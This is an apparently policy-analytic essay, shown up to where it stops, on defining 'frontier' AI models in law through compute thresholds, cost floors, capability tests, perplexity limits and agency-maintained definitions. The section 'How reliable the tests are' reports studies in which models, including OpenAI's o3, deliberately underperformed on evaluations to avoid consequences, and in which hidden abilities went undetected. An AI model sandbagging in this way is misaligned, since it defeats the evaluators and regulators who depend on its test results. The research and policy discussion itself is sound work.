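Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to reach it falls threefold a year. That rate was a middling assumption in 2025, when Epoch AI gave a range of 1.8× to 5.3× for existing estimates. After three years, the capability would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could reproduce it without crossing California's threshold or even the EU's lower one. If chips also improve by 49% a year, the cost of renting them for the training run falls from $70 million to about $800,000 over the same period. With Epoch AI's newer best guess of 10× a year, the requirement would fall to 10^23 FLOP, which at least 324 models had passed by May 2025.

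If the largest training runs grow 5× a year, they reach about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, and the 10^26 threshold is less than 1% of that. A run at the threshold costs about $21 million, so many companies that aren't trying to lead the field will cross it.

Some of these new models could be dangerous. A general-purpose model trained with 10^26 FLOP in the third year benefits from three years of better methods, so it should be more capable than the model that first caused alarm. Covering it is a mistake only if the original capability was never very dangerous, if defenders have since caught up, or if the compute went into something else. (Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes three video generators.) Failing to cover the missed model is a clearer mistake, because by assumption it has exactly the capability that worried legislators.

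### Getting more from the same training run

Better training algorithms are one problem for compute thresholds. Another is that developers and users can raise a model's performance in ways that a count of training compute measures poorly or not at all.

Reasoning at run time is the clearest case. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. With 100 billion parameters, it uses about 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens, and 10^16 if it reasons for 50,000 tokens first. Training compute is the same in both cases, and a customer may be the one who chooses the longer reasoning. Epoch AI doesn't estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores, because reasoning models may not follow the usual relationship between compute and scores. It thinks o1 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that o3-mini, which matched it in mathematics and coding,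 took less.

Reinforcement learning also takes compute to generate and score a model's attempts at tasks. The formula above omits this compute, so it has to be added separately. The gains can be large compared with the extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

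Synthetic data is material that one model generates for training another. Under a recital to the EU's AI Act, the compute used to generate it counts towards the training total. New York's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, and a developer who buys the data from another company may not know how much compute went into it. This problem is worse with distillation, as noted earlier.

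In 2024, Heim and Koessler foresaw that pre-training might become less important, but they expected any such change to be gradual. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, later that year. Training compute still matters, though, because the strongest reasoning models start from large pre-trained ones.

### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI's published tally lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so today's numbers are certainly higher. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The models came from about a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, so a regulator must deal with fewer organisations than models.

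Epoch AI forecasts how many models will exceed a threshold by first projecting the largest training run in each future year from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that models' training compute will be distributed relative to the largest run of the time much as it has been since 2010, with some adjustment for how many developers stay near the frontier. Finally, it draws simulated models from that distribution and counts those above the threshold.

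The table gives the forecasts for three scenarios. In the conservative one, disappointing progress causes investment to level off. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. The last column counts models released in 2030 that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster, 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Models near the largest run, 2030 |
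|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

These counts cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. This makes little difference near the frontier, but further from it, Epoch AI thinks the full number could be four times higher or more. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model the company built from it, are a single entry. A law that requires a new report for each substantially modified version would therefore produce many more reports than the table has models.

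The forecast doesn't include the effect of regulation itself, and its counts can change by up to a factor of two depending on which past year's pattern is used. Even its conservative scenario has dozens of models above the threshold by 2030. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP helps for only about a year, and the median forecast still has more than 100 models above it by 2030. Another Epoch AI report, *AI in 2030*, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. With Grok 4 as the 2025 baseline, 10^26 FLOP would be about a five-thousandth of the compute used in the largest run of 2030.

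### Dollar floors

A law can exempt smaller developers by also requiring that a training run cost more than a set amount. California's vetoed SB 1047, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered a model only if both its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to value the compute at average cloud prices, so a company that owned its chips couldn't have got below $100 million by writing down their cost.

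At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the $100 million minimum would already have been stricter than the 10^26 FLOP threshold. After three more years of cheaper chips, the same money would buy about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The minimum would therefore have automatically raised the amount of compute needed for coverage, and excluded companies that crossed 10^26 FLOP only because chips had become cheaper.

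The $100 million floor reduces over-inclusion but makes under-inclusion worse. The $800,000 model in the example above falls far below it. SB 1047 required a state agency to revise the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the agency could not change the floor, which would change only with inflation. If the agency had found a dangerous model at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and lowered the compute threshold to cover it, the floor would still have excluded the model.

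Joining the conditions with "or" has the opposite effect. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million. As chips get cheaper, a training run will pass 10^26 operations long before it costs $100 million, so the cost condition will add fewer and fewer models.

### Separate lines for fine-tuned and distilled models

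Under SB 1047's second threshold, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the bill was intended to keep the original developer responsible for foreseeable dangers from modified copies. The threshold was nearly 80% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so it would have protected small businesses, but it would also have left almost nobody who altered a model with duties of their own. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original training compute, so fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 FLOP takes about 10^24, a thirtieth of the threshold, and removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

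New York's current law has no separate threshold for companies that further train an existing model. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds later training to the original total, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a natural reading, a company that downloads someone else's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and trains it a little more is not covered, because it hasn't used enough compute itself. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the act applies to them.

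Before the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The rule addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss distilled models, and its removal left a gap.

The gap is smaller than it looks, however, because the act put duties only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a frontier model for $6 million would have had no duties, and could have made about sixteen such models before its total spending reached $100 million. In practice, the clause mostly extended large developers' duties to their smaller models.

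The clause had other gaps. It applied only to models distilled from a frontier model that had itself met the 10^26 and $100 million tests, so it did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model. It also required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which someone would have had to establish by testing. When a developer trains on another company's outputs without permission, that developer may be the only one who knows. Dropping the clause made the law simpler, but a revised clause without the $100 million condition could have covered developers that New York's law now misses.

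### Michigan's cumulative test

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) sets its thresholds in dollars rather than FLOP. It covers a developer that has built a general-purpose model with at least $5 million of compute and has used at least $100 million of compute on such models in the previous 12 months. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to *HB 4668* (2025) on LegiList, a site that tracks state legislation.

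The Michigan bill adds up a developer's spending across models, so it covers companies that per-model thresholds can miss. A company that trained twenty models at $5 million each would be covered, even if every model were far below 10^26 FLOP. A company can learn as much from a series of medium-sized models as from one giant run. To limit the burden, the bill lets a covered developer explain in its safety protocol which low-risk models it is leaving out.

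The 12-month window is harder to defend. A company that trained a dangerous model, sold access to it and then stopped training would no longer be covered after a year, even if millions of people were still using the model. New York's original law avoided this by adding up spending with no time limit. Neither version covers a developer that needs only $800,000 to train such a model.

### Thresholds that move

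A relative threshold covers any model that uses more than some share of the compute in the largest run, such as a tenth. The last column of the table gives an idea of how many models that would be. In the median scenario there are 11 in 2030, while a total of 235 models have passed 10^26 by then. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first number counts one year's releases and the second is cumulative, but it shows why a regulator with a fixed staff might like a relative threshold. In Epoch AI's historical data, the number of models that close to the largest run has grown by only about 11% a year.

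A relative threshold stops covering known dangers sooner than a fixed one. Suppose a capability first appears in the largest training run, at 10^27 FLOP, and both thresholds start at 10^26. If the compute needed for that capability falls threefold a year, another developer can reach it below the fixed threshold in a little over two years. If the relative threshold also rises fivefold a year, a developer can reach the capability below that threshold in about ten months. This may be acceptable for duties meant to discover new dangers, such as testing at the frontier, but it is much less acceptable for duties meant to contain known ones.

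Developers would also need to know a competitor's figures, as they would under a trigger set as a share of the largest budget. One company's very large training run could immediately exempt all its competitors from the law. An agency could avoid both problems by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing a new threshold once a year, which is close to ordinary periodic updating.

It isn't obvious whether an update should raise or lower a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same danger now takes less compute. Cheaper chips, growing numbers of small developers, and evidence that models near the threshold are safe are reasons to raise it. Society may also have become better or worse at coping with misuse, which could justify a change in either direction. SB 1047's annual review allowed the threshold to move either way,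 subject to the dollar floor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the responsible official raise its training-compute threshold but not lower it. The threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and must be reviewed at least every two years. The Act tells the official to aim for a threshold that includes the models posing catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But if better algorithms made a 10^25 FLOP model dangerous, the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. This protects start-ups from an agency that keeps widening its own remit, but it also means that dangerous models below the threshold would stay uncovered unless Congress stepped in.

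New York's compute threshold is written into the statute, so only the legislature can change it. From 2028, the new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report that can recommend amendments, but even a legislature that acted on them promptly would be relying on outdated information.

A regulator could instead adjust for progress by setting the threshold in *effective compute*, meaning compute scaled up to reflect better algorithms. In the example above, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years would count as using 10^26 effective FLOP and would stay covered. Heim and Koessler agree that this tracks risk better but find it much harder to measure. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that two honest experts could disagree about whether the same model is covered. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, supporters of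 the bill at one stage described it as also covering "other models with similar capabilities". That phrase would have dealt with the efficiency problem, but it is a capability trigger, and the bill's later text doesn't include it.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should only determine which models get a closer look, whereas most of these criticisms assume that it settles which models are dangerous. In their scheme, a developer above the line notifies the government, tests the model and assesses the risks, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs. The regulator might require a few precautions from the start, such as securing the model's parameters, and drop them if the tests are reassuring.

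Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer study. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant is above a set level before it orders a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to study the harm they might cause, although reaching that number doesn't itself make a platform harmful.

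In general, a crude measure should trigger only light duties. California's lower tier follows this principle fairly well, because a developer that is wrongly covered mainly has to write a short report. SB 1047 followed it less well, because it required a developer above the threshold to have a way to shut the model down completely in place before training began, and to pay for an outside audit every year, whatever its tests found.

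This filter handles over-inclusion well. If 235 models have crossed the threshold by 2030 and most pass a quick screening test, the filter will have placed little burden on their developers. It handles under-inclusion much less well, because a model below the threshold never undergoes the test that would have revealed its danger. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws partly cover such models, and that regulators can add other triggers, such as the number of users. A user count would help with a popular model, but a small model that is good at designing pathogens may have very few users.

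A lower threshold would catch more of these models, and it fits the principle of pairing crude measures with light duties if crossing it triggers only a notice and a screening test. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would still cover our example model after three years. But by then it would be less than a four-thousandth of the compute used in the largest training run, and the agency would be screening a large share of the industry to find a few models. If the compute needed to train such a model had fallen 10× a year instead, even this threshold would miss it.

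## Rules triggered by what a model can do

A capability trigger depends on how a model performs in a test, so a developer can't escape it by training the model cheaply. Even legislators who chose other triggers expect to need something like it. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The hard part is turning a phrase such as "can help make a biological weapon" into a measurement that developers, regulators and courts will all accept.

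### From a harm to a pass mark

Drafters of capability-based rules start by naming the harm. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since rescinded, covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, quotes the order's examples, including "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That wording leaves open how far the barrier must fall and who counts as a non-expert.

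OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, is more precise. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because each new model may add only a little to the one before it, and a long series of small steps might otherwise never cross the threshold.

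Evaluators then need a safe substitute for the harmful task, since they can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen. They can use written questions about laboratory problems, planning exercises that experts mark, or trials in which novices practise similar techniques on harmless material. Written questions are cheap enough to put to thousands of models, while a laboratory trial takes months. OpenAI's framework uses automated tests for an early indication, followed by experts or laboratory studies if the scores are high enough.

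Evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A model that refuses every dangerous question can score close to zero even if it could answer them all. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding. Executive Order 14110 similarly counted a model's dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards to block them.

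A capability threshold can apply only when a model is proven to have the capability, or whenever the developer cannot rule it out. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a similar weapons threshold. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it met that definition. Both companies chose caution at their own expense. A law requiring the same caution would put the burden of proof on developers, and small developers might not be able to afford the studies needed to show that their models fall below the threshold.

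Someone must also decide who runs the tests. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that companies can evaluate their own work or that government agencies can hire enough experts. He also warns against copying credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. He prefers something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, with independent standards and long experience of how products fail. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

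*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing models before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. But a test's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

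Finally, the rule must allow for what other people will do with the model. Executive Order 14110 covered a model that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks. How much modification to allow for depends on access. If customers can only send questions to a company's servers, testing the model with good tools may be enough. If the developer plans to publish the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. A regulator could add a safety margin, for instance by setting the pass mark 10 points below the score that causes concern. But the size of the margin would be a guess about future techniques, and a larger margin would cover more harmless models.

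### Screening 2,000 models to find 20

Even a good test produces many false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose a regulator screens 2,000 models, 20 of them hazardous, with a test that catches 90% of the hazardous models and clears 95% of the others. These figures are hypothetical and probably overstate how well a real test would perform.

| | Test raises an alarm | Test clears the model | Total |
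|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not hazardous | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

Only 18 of the 117 alarms, or about 15%, are real. If an alarm led directly to a ban, the regulator would wrongly ban 99 models to stop 18 hazardous ones. If it led to a closer examination, the screening would spare 1,883 developers that examination and miss two hazardous models, which is a much better result.

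The same test would look far more accurate on a short list of frontier models. If 10 of 20 models were hazardous, it would raise nine true alarms and an average of 0.5 false alarms. Good results on frontier models are therefore weak evidence that a test will work well on other developers' models.

Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower pass mark might catch 19 of the 20 hazardous models but clear only 85% of the harmless ones. False alarms would rise from 99 to 297, which is 198 more to catch one more hazardous model. Whether that is justified depends on the harm. It might be for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but it probably isn't for one that finds common software flaws.

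A second test helps more. If the regulator gave the 117 flagged models an independent test of the same quality, about 16 hazardous and five harmless ones would remain flagged. But the number of hazardous models missed would rise from two to about four, and the calculation assumes that the tests fail for unrelated reasons. Two sets of written questions would probably misclassify the same models, so a written test followed by a laboratory study is a better pairing.

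### When the capability appears only after training

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments should base rules on compute as a proxy for capabilities. He accepts that using capabilities themselves would be more direct, but objects that developers often learn what a system can do only after training or even deploying it, when it may already have caused harm or been stolen.

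Testing a model after training but before release is usually early enough to address misuse by customers. It is too late to prevent theft during training, and it doesn't address internal use unless the law also requires a test before internal use begins. Developers can test unfinished versions, and Belfield himself wants independent evaluations throughout training. These tests give some warning, but a model may improve sharply in the last stages of training or when somebody later adds tools.

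The objection is strongest for the first developer to reach a capability. Later developers know that the capability exists, roughly how large a model needs to be, and what scores earlier models achieved. A company that sets out to match a published hacking model should not be very surprised if it succeeds. The first developer is nearly always a frontier company, which rules based on size or compute already cover. A capability trigger is therefore most useful for later developers, whose models are easier to predict.

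In his case for compute, Belfield also assumes that frontier training will remain limited to five to ten very large companies. He acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken his case.

### The incentive not to test

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would avoid looking for capabilities that bring them under the law, and the objection holds even for a fairly responsible company. For example, a test might cost $100,000 and have a 10% chance of finding a dangerous capability, which would trigger legal duties costing $5 million. Running the test would then cost the developer $600,000 on average, while skipping it would cost nothing unless something went wrong.

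The law can reverse this by treating an untested model as if it had failed. Not testing would then cost $5 million for certain. But applying that rule to all 2,000 models would be wasteful, since most of their developers would have to spend $100,000 to show that a harmless model is harmless. A regulator would need a cheap way to choose which models require the full test. It could use compute, scores on public benchmarks, or whether the model was derived from one already known to be dangerous.

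Another answer is to have someone other than the developer do the testing. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers of the most advanced systems to give a federal evaluation programme whatever it needs before deployment, including a system's data, weights and architecture. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* supports the bill partly because officials would learn about these systems before the public could use them. Outside testing would remove the developer's control over what the government finds. It would be much harder with thousands of developers, many of them abroad, unless they publish their weights.

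A penalty for recklessness would discourage a company that suspected a danger from choosing not to check. It would do less to influence a developer who never thought of the danger, which is more likely on small teams without safety staff. Companies now publish many of their own test results, but under heavy penalties they would publish fewer, because each one could become evidence against them.

### How reliable the tests are

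*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described AI as lacking a rigorous science of evaluation. Research since then has identified more specific weaknesses in evaluations. One is that a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, gave OpenAI's o3 model chemistry questions and documents from which it could learn that a high score might prevent its deployment. In some runs o3 deliberately gave wrong answers. This shows that a model can work out what a pass mark is for, and it could do the same with a legal threshold, which would be public. The researchers built the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often models deliberately underperform in ordinary tests.

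In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify which ones were hiding something. Asking in different ways did not dependably reveal the hidden skills. Further training on a single correct example restored full performance, but it sometimes also improved honest models, which then looked as if they had been sandbagging.

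That drawback may not matter much for a capability trigger, because the regulator needs to know what a model can do with modest effort, whether or not the model was hiding it. Access matters more, because testers can't train a model they can only reach through a company's website. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the one that could rule out significant deception by the company.

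Evaluators can also disagree about how dangerous a model is even when they agree on its score. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored about 44% on the whole test. Judging by these scores alone, o3 might be able to advise a novice as an expert would.

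*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, found much less benefit from AI. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models on harmless tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

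That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. A regulator looking only at the written test would probably have warned about this generation of models, while one looking only at the trial might have cleared it. The trial deserves more weight because it measures something closer to the actual harm, but today's models are considerably stronger than those of mid-2025 and will have changed again by the time a new trial finishes. Written tests are therefore best suited to deciding which models need closer study, and are poor grounds for a ban.

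Few governments are ready to test what a model can do. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

### Specialised biological models

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can help design medicines, and might also help an expert design a more dangerous virus. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of genetic code (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2025). The usual formula gives a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 2% of California's threshold and would cost roughly $1.6 million at the rental price used earlier.

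Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, partly to prevent misuse. Because they also published the weights, others could train the model on those viruses. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not been trained on, but was only slightly better than chance at recognising mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity. So the safeguard was easy to weaken, though the resulting model was some way from being able to design a weapon.

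Laws for general-purpose models tend to miss these systems, whatever trigger they use. The capability definition in Executive Order 14110 applied only to models trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, so it would have excluded a model trained only on genomes, however dangerous. The order's temporary compute rule was a cruder trigger but covered such models better, because it set a special threshold of 10^23 FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

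Many university groups can afford the roughly $70,000 it costs to rent enough chips to reach a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and most of the models above it will be useful and harmless. A capability test could separate these from the dangerous ones, but the usual tests consist of questions about laboratory procedure, which a genome model can't answer. Evaluators would have to ask it to predict, for example, which mutations make a virus more infectious, and then check the predictions against known results. Checking new designs would mean making them, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

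The harm also needs a different definition. A novice would struggle to use Evo 2, so OpenAI's test of help to novices would find little. The more likely user is a trained biologist, or a general-purpose AI agent that can operate the specialised model for someone less skilled. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI as leading general or specialised models and the agents built on them, with no fixed amount of compute. Their report comes from a committee of the World Internet Conference, and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent as well as European researchers. Defining frontier AI by capability therefore has some international support, although agreeing on a test is much harder than agreeing on a definition.

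### Banning the precursors of superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most sweeping capability trigger so far. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines this as any system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or any system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. In an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar worded the comparison with humans as "match or exceed".

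That change of wording matters because a model could match people years before it exceeded them. It also matters which people the model is compared with, since a system might outperform an average adult at most written tasks and still do worse than specialists at many of them. Under the second definition, evaluators would have to test for stand-ins such as hacking, deception and long-term planning, because nobody can test directly whether a system could disempower humanity.

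The bill's intended stand-ins are six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would also ban any system with one of these traits, each of which it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill, also lists the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

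These traits are too vague to use as triggers. "Uplift" has no clear meaning without a particular user and a point of comparison, and OpenAI's framework specifies both. Almost any chatbot can deceive somebody if asked to write a convincing lie. Lorica raises the same problem for bans on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He asks whether it would count if a coding agent improved a company's training software, or ran experiments and picked the best results.

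Reason argues that the bill would outlaw leading models already in use, and cites the sponsors' statement that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. That reading seems right. The sponsors may not mind, because they want to stop advanced development until new rules exist. But Reason also reports that the ban covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, and that criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison in some cases. Once a model with one of the traits is available to download, everyone with a copy would possess it, so a ban aimed at a few laboratories could also apply to a student who has the model on a laptop.

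American law has banned things by their features before. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 listed features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts, and manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles without them. A model's tendency to deceive is harder to check for than a bayonet mount, which an inspector could see, because it may show up in one test and not in another.

The bill is built around capabilities, and its new Department of Artificial Intelligence could write precise tests into its rules, with advice from a scientific board. But the temporary pause has to work from the first day, so it relies on compute instead. Stan reports that the pause would apply at once to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more.

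### Perplexity as a limit on general ability

A law can use a model's general ability as a proxy for danger instead of listing specific dangers. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 did this in a clause that the final bill dropped. The clause covered any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. It would have kept pace with better algorithms and applied before training ended. The European Union's test of "high-impact capabilities" also measures general ability. But a regulator can learn little about the dangers of a genome model from its general ability.

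On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that companies be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

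To calculate it, an evaluator gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

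Perplexity has advantages for a regulator because it can be measured without experts to mark answers, changes smoothly as a model improves, and is available throughout training. The prediction error L in the scaling law given earlier is the natural logarithm of perplexity. At 10^26 FLOP, the law gives an L of about 1.80 and a perplexity of 6.05. Ten times as much compute lowers perplexity only to 5.87, a change of 3%, so a limit would have to be very precise. Two companies would also need to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same units, because their models divide text into tokens differently.

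Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last criticism is especially serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could therefore keep its model's perplexity steady while improving the skills that most worry regulators.

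A company can easily game the score because it wants a bad one. For example, further training could make a model worse at predicting ordinary prose without reducing its programming skill. Requiring companies to report the best score from any stage of training would help, but an outsider would need access to the unfinished versions to check it.

Passing the human score on perplexity also has little to do with being smarter than humans. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that even small models of the time beat people at predicting the next token, though those models were far worse than people at most useful work. Perplexity could be one of several signals that a frontier model needs full testing, but it can't identify a dangerous model by itself, and relying on it would miss smaller developers who train models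 for a single dangerous skill.

### Letting CAISI maintain the definition

If no single measure will last, legislators could direct an agency to replace measures as they become outdated. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, in consultation with industry, and to update it regularly. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend letting policymakers change the metric itself, not just the threshold.

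CAISI is a reasonable choice because it already tests models and has compared American systems with Chinese ones. The House discussion draft also gives it a role, in a subtitle that covers definitions and the centre, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan. Outside bodies could share the work, since the draft defines "independent verification organizations".

Regulators would struggle to keep these rules up to date. *Legal Considerations* explains that a US agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. Open-weight models catch up with the frontier in hacking in about half a year. In the 1990s, American officials had to keep raising the computing-speed limit in their export controls on supercomputers because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. Eventually, that way of measuring computers became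 obsolete.

Congress can shorten the process and should state clearly that CAISI may choose new tests as well as new pass marks. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If a statute mentioned only "similar performance" and CAISI set a score to define it, a developer whose model scored just above that mark could challenge it in court.

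Maldonado's proposal also leaves open whether a short list of models matters more than covering every dangerous one. She wants the definition to cover a relatively small number of models and to identify both today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks. Toner and Fist treat the technological frontier and the greatest risks as separate meanings of "frontier", and the two don't always pick out the same models. Once cheap models acquire a dangerous skill, CAISI would have to either leave some of them out or let the list grow. Testing can't settle that choice, because it depends on how many developers the law should govern. Congress would do better to decide that before delegating the definition to CAISI.

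## The European Union's systemic-risk designation

The European Union already combines a capability test with a compute threshold. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest model duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model meets the legal test if it is as capable as the most advanced models, but most developers subject to these duties are covered because they used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less.

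### Which models count as general-purpose

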